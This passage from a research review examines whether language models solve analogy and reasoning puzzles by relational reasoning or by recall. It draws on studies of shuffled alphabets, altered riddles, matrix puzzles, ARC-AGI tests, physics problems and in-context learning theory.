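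| Further differences between source and target | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

The averages show that people did better, but only a comparison between alphabets can show whether the altered alphabets were the reason. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed nearly level from the ordinary alphabet through to the symbols, while all three models lost accuracy, most of all on the symbols. On problems with one further difference, people's accuracy also dropped substantially on symbols. With three further differences, both people and models did poorly whatever the alphabet (nobody attempted symbols at that level). The evidence that altered alphabets hurt models more than people therefore comes mainly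 from the simplest problems. The hardest problems could hardly have shown this, because scores that start near 20% have little room to fall.

### Is counting the obstacle?

Webb and colleagues accept that the models failed on these problems but think the cause was difficulty with counting. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in Hodel and West's alphabet. For distances of up to two places in either direction, GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time. Random guessing within that range would be right about 20% of the time.

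They then gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. One of the problems was:

q a h v → q a h m; k w b f → ?

GPT-4 wrote a short program that looked up each letter's position. Programs usually count from zero, so the source letters became 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17. From these numbers GPT-4 derived the rule that the last item moves up two places. It then ran more code to move f two places and gave the right answer, k w b t. The prompt had not mentioned code or positions.

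When GPT-4 could run code, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of 196 people. It solved 21.7% of the problems without code, and the code-running version solved 22.5% when the researchers told it not to run code, so the code itself must have made the difference. Writing out its reasoning without code helped GPT-4 somewhat, but its accuracy remained well below people's. Hodel and West's problems were online by the time OpenAI trained this version of GPT-4, but it is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because it did equally well with code on a new shuffled alphabet.

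Accuracy varied widely by type of problem. In the 2024 preprint of the reply, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems. It missed all 20 that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter and 14 of the 20 that involved sorting. However, 22 of those 34 errors followed some other valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters. GPT-4 also missed nine of the ten problems that extended a sequence by a two-place step. In those nine, it had not run code on the source and had wrongly assumed a one-place step, the kind of error the counting explanation predicts.

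Lewis and Mitchell object that a solver only needs to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. Their comprehension checks tested this understanding by showing a model the alphabet and asking which letter comes after or before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter or symbol correctly. It also always named the previous symbol correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when the shuffling had moved one of the letters involved. GPT-3 found the next letter 82% of the time in such cases.

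GPT-4 could find a letter's neighbour almost perfectly but could hardly ever tell how far apart two letters were. The two tasks require different operations. To name the letter after k, a model can find k in the list and copy the next letter, which transformers commonly do. To give the distance from k to b, it has to find both letters, compare their positions and produce a number.

Solving an analogy involves some of what each check tests. The solver sees both k and b in the source and has to recognise how they are related, then sees only r in the target and has to produce the letter related to it in the same way. The next-letter check covers the target half of a problem with one-place steps. The distance check is closer to the source half but requires more than a one-place problem does, since there the solver only has to notice that the second letter directly follows the first. Neither check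 alone can establish why a model fails.

Counting is therefore a good explanation for errors on problems with two-place steps. In the preprint, GPT-4 without code did much worse on these than on problems with one-place steps. People did too, unlike the students in Hodel and West's study. Counting is a weaker explanation for errors on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, which used one-place steps. On those problems, the models' accuracy fell most with symbols, even though GPT-4 passed every neighbour check on the symbols.

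### What belongs to the ability being tested

Psychologists who study children face the same difficulty. A child may fail a reasoning test because the instructions were confusing or because there was too much to remember. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use the term "auxiliary task demands" for challenges that come with a test but are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Putting sums into a story, for example, adds a demand for reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

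They measured the effect of one such demand with the digit matrices of Webb and colleagues. Thirteen open models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, either wrote the missing cell or chose from a fixed set of answers, with the choice determined by the probabilities they gave each answer. The models generally did better when they only had to choose, and the advantage tended to be larger for smaller models. During training, one model, OLMo 7B, improved at choosing answers earlier than it improved at writing them. A model can therefore have partly learned to solve the matrices and still fail when it has to write the answer.

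Webb and colleagues regard counting as an auxiliary demand of this kind. Whether they are right depends on what a letter-string problem is supposed to measure. If it measures the ability to apply a known relation to new items, then finding the letters' positions is a preliminary step, and code that supplies them removes an irrelevant obstacle. But the relation in these problems is order, so a solver who can't see that b comes two places after k has not yet found the relation to apply. If relational reasoning includes noticing how items in an unfamiliar list relate to each other, then the code did part of the task.

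Besides counting, the code converted an unfamiliar alphabet into whole numbers, which are probably the most common ordered sequence in any training text. A model with a learned template for number patterns could continue 12 13 14 15 → 12 13 14 17 without any more general grasp of order. Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve unfamiliar problems by translating them into familiar ones, and GPT-4 chose this translation without being told to. That makes it hard to explain its answers as recall of a stored item, but it could still have succeeded by applying a template after a well-chosen translation.

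### Children, adults and models with three alphabets

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, made the problems easy enough for 7- to 9-year-olds. They tested 42 children at a Dutch school, 62 adults and four models on five short problems in each of three alphabets: Latin, Greek (which the children knew only as "secret code" letters) and an invented list of symbols. For example, if a b changes to a c, then g h should change to g i. In the symbol list, which begins \* @ % !, the equivalent problem changes \* @ to \* %.

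The researchers ran each model about as many times as they had people in a group, shifting the letters in each problem to make new versions. These were the average scores:

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

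On the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o was close to the adults and clearly ahead of the children. On symbols, every model was behind the children. This pattern is more informative than the gap between people and models in any one column, because the children did no worse with symbols they had never used as an alphabet. They were far from perfect, but apparently not because the symbols were unfamiliar.

Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this well in all three alphabets (Latin, Greek and symbols), but its analogy score still fell from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did it well in Latin and Greek, but its analogy score fell from 85% to 63%. Failing to find neighbours therefore can't explain either drop. It may explain Llama's, because Llama did well on this task in Latin and Greek but not with symbols.

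Another check tested each rule in a separate problem. All four models could repeat a character in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of the alphabet's order. With symbols, they had trouble moving two places forward or any distance back. They sometimes succeeded at moving one place forward, the step that most resembles predicting the next token.

Some models scored higher when the symbols were in a familiar order, even though the prompt contained the full list. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers rearranged the symbols to match their order in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters on computers. Claude 3.5's score on symbol problems rose from 40% to 72%, the same as its score in Greek. Gemma's rose from 4% to 36%, and GPT-4o's stayed at 60%. The rules did not change, so Claude and Gemma were probably using an order from their training data as well as the one in the prompt.

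The models also made an error that people did not make, giving literal answers between 5% and 21% of the time. For example, they changed g h to g c c because a b had changed to a c c. Stevenson and colleagues accept that such answers could be considered correct. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's score over all three alphabets from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66% but below the adults' 89%.

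Some of the testing conditions favoured the models. They received a worked example that people did not, their earlier answers stayed in the prompt, and the researchers used the best of five wordings of the problems. However, the researchers also limited the models' answers to ten tokens, a more serious disadvantage because that leaves room for a few letters but not for writing out the alphabet or counting along it. A child could run a finger along the list before answering. These results therefore describe what four models from 2024 could do in a single step. Webb and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 did somewhat better when it could write out its reasoning.

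### Moved blanks and reworded stories

Alphabets are not the only convention that can be changed. In the digit matrices, the empty cell is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, as in this simple grid:

| First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ? | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each row repeats one digit, so the answer is 8, and it would be just as easy to find with the blank in the usual place. In other problems, Lewis and Mitchell kept the blank in its usual place and replaced the digits with symbols. They omitted the problems in which digits rise or fall, because symbols have no inherent order. Between them, 301 people solved the three versions.

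| | Original digits | Moved blank | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both more accurate than people on the original problems. Their accuracy barely changed when symbols replaced the digits, but it fell by about 33 percentage points when the blank was moved. GPT-3.5 may have misread the format, since it located the blank in only six of nine test grids, while GPT-4 located it in all nine.

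The symbol result counts against the idea that the models recalled particular digits or number patterns, because they could apply the same rules to items that seldom appear in such grids. The moved-blank result suggests that this ability depended on where the blank was. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and that is the answer when the blank is at the bottom right. If the blank is in an earlier row, the model has to infer the rule from complete rows on either side and write the answer after the end of the grid.

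A model using a stored template would succeed with new fillers and fail with a new layout. This explanation also fits the steep drop in GPT-3's accuracy on logic problems when the digits changed places within their cells. But GPT-4 solved nearly half of the altered problems. A template that worked only for the last cell would have solved almost none, because the model had to write the answer rather than pick it from a list. GPT-4 therefore had either several templates or a more general method that it applied unreliably.

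Defenders of the models could call the moved blank an auxiliary demand too. Hu and Frank consider demands low when a test resembles the training objective, and by that standard the original layout, with the blank at the end, is unusually favourable to a language model. GPT-4's 47.7% with the moved blank may therefore underestimate its ability to find the rules, but its original 81% is also less impressive as a comparison with people, who gained nothing from that layout.

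Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the test that uses stories with matching or mismatched causes. GPT-4 chose the correct story in all 18 problems when that story came first, but in 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. The order of the stories doesn't change their causal structure, so some of GPT-4's correct choices must have come from a preference for the first answer.

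They noticed that a solver could take another shortcut, picking the right answer by comparing sentences without considering what causes what. In one problem, a mule finds some pears, thinks they look rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. The correct match is about a girl who thinks some records look bad, wants to check, can't afford them and is disappointed. The sentences of these two stories correspond almost one for one, but the wrong story's sentences don't match the mule story's this closely.

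When the researchers reworded the correct stories to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. The shortcut seems to have helped both. With only 18 stories, GPT-4's larger drop may be due to chance. The effect of answer order is better evidence that GPT-4 and people differ, since people showed no such effect.

### Riddles with the trick removed

All the models in these letter, matrix and story tests date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since released reasoning models, which they train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Such a model could number the letters of a shuffled alphabet as it reasons, so it might well solve the problems that GPT-4 failed. A search found no tests of 2026 reasoning models on shuffled alphabets. The May 2026 review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility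 of Computational Models of Analogy* still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its discussion of letter strings.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a different kind of altered problem in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied. In one riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over.

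These altered riddles require different reasoning from the originals, so they are not counterfactual variants in Wu and colleagues' sense. They are designed so that recalling the original solution gives the wrong answer, although they should be easier than the originals for a solver who works from the numbers.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times. One hundred adults each answered three original and three altered riddles.

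| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from answering as if the original trick were still there. The comparison with people on the original riddles slightly favors the models, because the researchers excluded the few answers from participants who already knew a riddle but could not do the same for the models. The important result is the models' drop in performance on the altered riddles.

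Fascendini and colleagues then tested memory directly by showing each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version. Greater difficulty can't easily explain this, since people found the altered riddles easier, and remembering the original better should not make an easy problem hard. Of the altered problems discussed here, these give the most direct evidence that recall can displace reasoning.

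It is less clear how far that applies to other problems. Riddles are unusually well suited to recall, because people repeat them in nearly the same words, and a question such as "How is that possible?" leads readers to look for a trick. Most riddles also have little to do with analogy. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the results provide little evidence about how these models perform when they have time to check a first answer.

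Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It had memorized as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its accuracy fell by only 10 points on the altered versions, compared with 63 for Claude. A model that has memorized a riddle and its solution can therefore still answer an altered version correctly.

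## Tests on new and unpublished problems

An altered riddle still looks like the original, so a remembered answer can interfere. Problems written after the model was trained, or whose answers were unpublished at the time, avoid this. The model may still have memorized the method, as GPT-3 may have done for the Digit Matrices, so success is stronger evidence of relational reasoning when the problem is less like published ones.

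### Matrix puzzles with longer rules and noisy values

A computer program can generate any number of new matrix puzzles. In I-RAVEN, a widely used set, each panel of a 3×3 grid has attributes such as size and colour, and each attribute follows its own rule along the rows. Language models receive the attributes as numbers. The I-RAVEN puzzles and their solutions are online, so a model may have trained on them. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) used an extended version called I-RAVEN-X.

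In I-RAVEN, an arithmetic rule relates three numbers. A row might contain 2, 5 and 7, because 2 + 5 = 7. Rows in I-RAVEN-X have ten panels, so the solver may have to add nine numbers to get the tenth:

31, 8, 112, 5, 64, 20, 9, 150, 1 → 400

Attributes can also take 1,000 different values instead of 10. The researchers can then add two kinds of noise that imitate imperfect eyesight. One gives every panel extra attributes with random values that follow no rule. The other makes values uncertain, so the prompt might describe a size as 5 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.3 and 6 with probability 0.1.

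In early 2025, Camposampiero and colleagues gave these puzzles to two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. The models chose from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%.

| Version | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| I-RAVEN-X, rows of ten and 1,000 values | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| The same, with ten irrelevant attributes | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| The same, with uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
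| The same, with both kinds of noise | 17.0% | 23.2% |

The noise caused almost all of o3-mini's drop from 86.6% to 17.0% and DeepSeek-R1's from 80.6% to 23.2%, rather than a failure to reason about unfamiliar problems. Longer rows and wider ranges lowered o3-mini's accuracy by 5.6 points and slightly raised DeepSeek-R1's. A model that had only stored templates for rows of three small numbers should have done much worse. The models did lose more accuracy on attributes that followed an arithmetic rule, where o3-mini fell from 74.4% to 60.8%.

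It is unclear why the two kinds of noise lowered scores so much more together. The true value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could take the most likely value each time and ignore any attribute without a rule. ARLC, a system designed for matrix puzzles, still reached 88.0% with both kinds of noise. But the prompt had also become very long, with 29 panels of 13 attributes each. Camposampiero and colleagues mention this length as a possible cause, along with a more general difficulty in reasoning about several uncertain values at once. Giving o3-mini more room to reason raised its score only to 31.0%. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to the limits of current models.

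When the models had to write the missing panel themselves, they sometimes found valid relations that the puzzle's designers had not intended, such as relations between the binary codes of the numbers. The researchers provided answer options partly to prevent this. This incidental finding is harder to explain by recall, because completing a familiar matrix template would be unlikely to produce relations between binary codes.

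### Hidden puzzles with a different rule each time

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each of its tasks has a different rule, whereas matrix puzzles reuse a small set of rules. A task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, typically three, from which the solver has to work out the rule. The solver then applies it to a new input and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid. The tasks require only ideas that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

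This small example has the same form, with digits for colours and a slash between rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 3 3 7 / 3 1 3 | 3 3 3 / 3 3 3 |
| Second pair | 8 2 8 / 8 8 5 | 8 8 8 / 8 8 8 |
| Test | 4 6 6 / 6 1 6 | ? |

If the rule is to fill the grid with its most common digit, the answer is all 6s. But in both pairs the most common digit is also the one at the top left, so a solver could fill the grid with the top-left digit instead and answer with all 4s. If the test input had been 6 4 6 / 6 1 6, both rules would have given all 6s, and nobody could have told from the answer which rule the solver used.

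ConceptARC, which Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell published in 2023, addresses this problem by grouping tasks around a concept, such as "same and different" or "inside and outside". A solver that understands the concept should do well on the whole group, while one that relies on an accidental feature will fail when that feature changes. This check is indirect, since a solver might understand the concept and still get a particular grid wrong. Asking for the rule in words is more direct, although the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer.

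ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, withholds some tasks to keep them out of training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in 2025. Commercial models have answered the "semi-private" tasks over the internet, so the models' developers could in principle have seen those tasks. The private tasks are for competition entries, which must run offline.

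Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the original ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. Every task is therefore solvable without training, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%, because the set could include a task that eight out of ten people failed.

The best competition entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at $0.20 per task. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that three other teams had passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Tasks in this format are now nearly solved, and because the test set was hidden, the winners' systems are very unlikely to have stored the answers.

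It is less clear what the winners' systems did instead. The best 2025 entry trained heavily on artificial ARC-like puzzles, which could supply a large stock of templates. It also used test-time training, which differs from in-context learning because the system adjusts its weights on each new task's examples before answering. Test-time adaptation was again among the successful methods in 2026, so the competition scores provide little evidence about what a language model can learn from its prompt alone.

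Small models can also solve some ARC puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, has 7 million weights and solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the given grids, then uses that description to fill in the missing one. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. It had no earlier training and therefore no text to recall, though its designers built assumptions about grids into the network.

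Familiarity with the format may also have helped commercial models, which receive ARC tasks as digits. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that some models referred to the right colours without being told which digit stood for which colour. They had presumably learned the code from ARC material in their training data. Chollet and colleagues argue that hiding the test tasks no longer prevents this kind of overfitting, because a reasoning model can combine what it knows about the public tasks to solve similar hidden ones. This is a kind of recall, but much human expertise also consists of using knowledge of familiar problems to solve similar ones.

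### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple video games. Players are not told the rules or the goal and have to discover both by acting. The games include no examples for a model to complete from a stored template, and ARC Prize again keeps some games hidden. People can solve all the games.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup, at a total cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in another, at about $19,000. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it decides to keep. The other setup, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are the results for several models by December, with Faisal's figures for the newer ones:

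| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The same model can score 30 to 48 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it keeps its earlier reasoning. The standard setup doesn't keep that reasoning, so a model may work out a rule and then lose it. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score after a similar change. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were therefore poor evidence that models could not infer the rules.

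The high scores are better evidence that models can reason about relations. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize also found that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. Although training text certainly includes games and may include general strategies for exploring them, a player has to learn the rules of a hidden game from the game itself, and will waste moves if it misjudges how the parts affect each other.

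### Physics calculations without a published answer

Someone can invent a puzzle in an afternoon, but research problems take more knowledge, and their answers may be known only to the person who set them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from theoretical physicists. Each has a numerical answer that is hard to guess, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

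Contributors often started from a calculation in one of their recent papers and changed it enough to need a new answer. For instance, one paper studies a model of a black hole in five spacetime dimensions, and the new problem is to find a related quantity, the Page time, in four. The solver has to adapt the equations, write a program to solve them numerically and take care at points where the equations break down.

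Each AI system worked alone, first with web search and then without it, and could write and run code in both conditions.

| System | Solved with web search | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's calculations cost less than $3 per problem on average. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but each time they found the error in the expert's solution. This is strong evidence against copying, because a model that had obtained the expected answers would have repeated the mistakes.

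Some problems may still have leaked, because a few contributors used AI tools while solving them. The models also relied heavily on stored knowledge. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from specialist papers, yet removing web search barely changed the scores. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an existing result using known techniques.

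The models made errors where recall alone was not enough. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM found the published paper and used its formulas for five dimensions, although the question was about four. This is the same kind of mistake as answering 83 to a sum in base 9. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 started from the same literature and made the necessary changes. Recall and reasoning are hard to separate as explanations here, because a solver must remember a method and then work out which parts of it still apply.

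### Proofs of open problems

No expert holds an unpublished answer to an open problem. Chandra and colleagues name several that AI agents have solved, including a long-standing conjecture about percolation and the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

The percolation conjecture concerns an endless grid of pipes, each open with probability *p* and otherwise blocked. When *p* is low, water entering at one point soon gets stuck. Above some critical value, it has a chance of flowing on forever. The conjecture is that this chance is zero exactly at the critical value, in any number of dimensions from two upwards. The conjecture now has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

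No training text contained this proof, and word statistics could not have produced one that passes the check. A stored template is also implausible, because mathematicians would have solved the problem long ago if a known pattern fitted all of it. The training text did contain many definitions, lemmas and methods. A system can combine these in many ways and discard the combinations that fail, particularly when a computer can check its work.

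It is therefore hard to judge from a finished proof how much insight each step needed. A system that rarely guesses well can still succeed with enough attempts and a reliable checker. But the attempts can't be random, because there are far too many possible combinations to search blindly. Something has to recognise that a method from one area fits a problem in another, which is close to what Gentner means by analogy. Human hints can't always account for this, because in some cases, according to Chandra and colleagues, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

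### What reasoning training changes

These results show more about what current models can do than about how they acquired the ability. Nobody had trained GPT-3 to solve analogies, but developers do train reasoning models to solve problems. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. If a model succeeds in mathematics or physics after such training, its ability did not emerge without direct training.

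A proof by a reasoning model is not evidence that abilities emerge with scale, because developers changed more than scale. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, they also added reasoning training, let models write thousands of tokens before answering, and gave them tools such as code and web search. A model trained only to predict the next token might still have gained some of the same abilities from size alone.

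*I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison between ordinary language models and reasoning models. On attributes with an arithmetic rule, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B averaged 59.3% on the original puzzles and 4.4% on the extended ones without noise. The average for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell less, from 80.5% to 63.0%.

The gap is less impressive than it looks because the ordinary models had to produce the missing values, while the reasoning models could choose from eight complete panels, and even a wrong panel may have some values right. With both kinds of noise, the reasoning models chose panels little better than at random but still got 41% and 45% of the arithmetic attributes right. They also wrote thousands of tokens per puzzle, while the ordinary models wrote about 21, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having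 more tokens to work with.

One pair of models is at least the same size. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 70B on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. On the extended puzzles, this version's arithmetic accuracy was 54.4%, against 0.4% for Llama-3 70B, but it chose the right panel no more often (72.0% against about 74%). If the improvement in arithmetic is real, it can't be due to a larger network.

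Chollet and colleagues think that reasoning models can reliably automate a task if the training text covers the necessary knowledge and there is a way to check the answers. Theoretical physics calculations meet both conditions. The researchers contrast this with human reasoning, which they say does not depend on knowledge in the same way. That contrast seems too sharp for specialised work. Chandra and colleagues point out that no human could attempt one of their problems without first looking up the paper that explains its notation. The contrast is more convincing for ARC puzzles, which people solve without preparation.

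### Having an ability and using it reliably

A single proof shows that a system can succeed, however many times it failed before, but everyday use requires consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 new questions in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

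The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They solved every question family when one success in four tries was enough, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

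Random errors alone could produce a fall of this size. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, it will get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885). Requiring more than four right answers would lower the score further. For the dispute over recall, it matters whether the errors are random or fall on the same variants every time. A model that fails a question now and then probably has the ability but applies it unreliably, while one that always fails when the layout changes may be relying on a template.

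The exam's failure rates also overstate how often models fail easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four tries. They had planned a category for analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", but the final exam contains none, so it provides no direct evidence about analogical reasoning.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a far larger visual gap. On tasks such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, a strong model on reasoning and coding tests, scored 3.5%. When a model fails a puzzle presented as a picture, it may have misread the picture, and the simplest way to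 check is to give it the same puzzle as text.

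## What the examples in the prompt contribute

Many of the puzzles described so far include worked examples, such as two complete lines in an ABA prompt, one changed string in a letter-string analogy, or a few pairs of grids in an ARC task. A model could learn the rule from these examples, or it could have already learned the rule in training and use the examples only to identify which of its learned rules applies.

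Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task learning and task recognition. In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to answers. In task recognition, it identifies a familiar task and relies on what it learned in training. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The reviews and the two labels are enough to identify the task, even if the labels stand next to the wrong reviews. Pan and colleagues therefore define task recognition as a prediction that does not depend on the pairing:

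p(answer | new input, input–label pairs) = p(answer | new input, inputs, labels)

On the right-hand side, the model has the same inputs and the same labels but no information about which went with which.

### Choosing among stored tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known mathematical account of how a model could select a task. Documents tend to keep to one pattern. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. If a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then mentions Marie Curie, the same inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

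Xie and colleagues call each such pattern a concept. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has stored, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The formula uses an integral because there may be a continuous range of concepts. By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its probability before the prompt times the probability it gives the prompt.

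Suppose a model has stored two rules for labelling film reviews. The usual rule labels a favourable review "positive", and the reversed rule labels it "negative". Before any demonstrations, the usual rule has a probability of 99% and the reversed rule 1%. Each rule produces its own label 90% of the time and the other label 10%. A favourable review labelled "negative" is nine times as likely under the reversed rule, so each such demonstration multiplies the odds of that rule by nine.

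| Reversed demonstrations | Probability of the reversed rule | Probability of answering "negative" to a favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

After four demonstrations, the model gives the opposite answers, although it had both rules from the start. If the prompt instead contains equal numbers of right and wrong labels, their effects cancel out and the usual rule stays at 99% probability. If training had given the reversed rule a probability of zero, no number of demonstrations could raise it.

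Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a model makes the best possible prediction. Their proof requires that each example's evidence for the right concept outweigh the noise from stringing unrelated examples together, and that the training text contain that concept. They tested this by training small transformers on artificial text generated from five concepts. The transformers could learn in context when a prompt followed one of the five, but failed when it followed a new one. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might still handle some new concepts by combining familiar parts, such as copying or reordering, with new content.

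*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) uses a different theory to reach a similar conclusion, that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Both theories assume that training text is a mixture of tasks, so identification is partly built into them. They show that identifying a task could be enough to explain in-context learning, but not that language models work this way.

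Real models also depart from Bayes' rule, so the Bayesian account is at best an approximation. The rule gives the same result whatever the order of independent examples, but reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' own transformer by 10 to 40 percentage points. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes another objection, from researchers who found that language models violate the martingale property. Under this property, a forecaster's expected future forecast equals the present one, since anyone who expects to change their mind in a particular direction should do so now.

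### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran the experiment that gave task recognition its strongest early support. They gave six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations with either correct or random labels. The 26 datasets covered tasks including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and multiple-choice question answering. They had each model predict the label from the input and, separately, the input from the label.

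Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes to the demonstrations mattered more:

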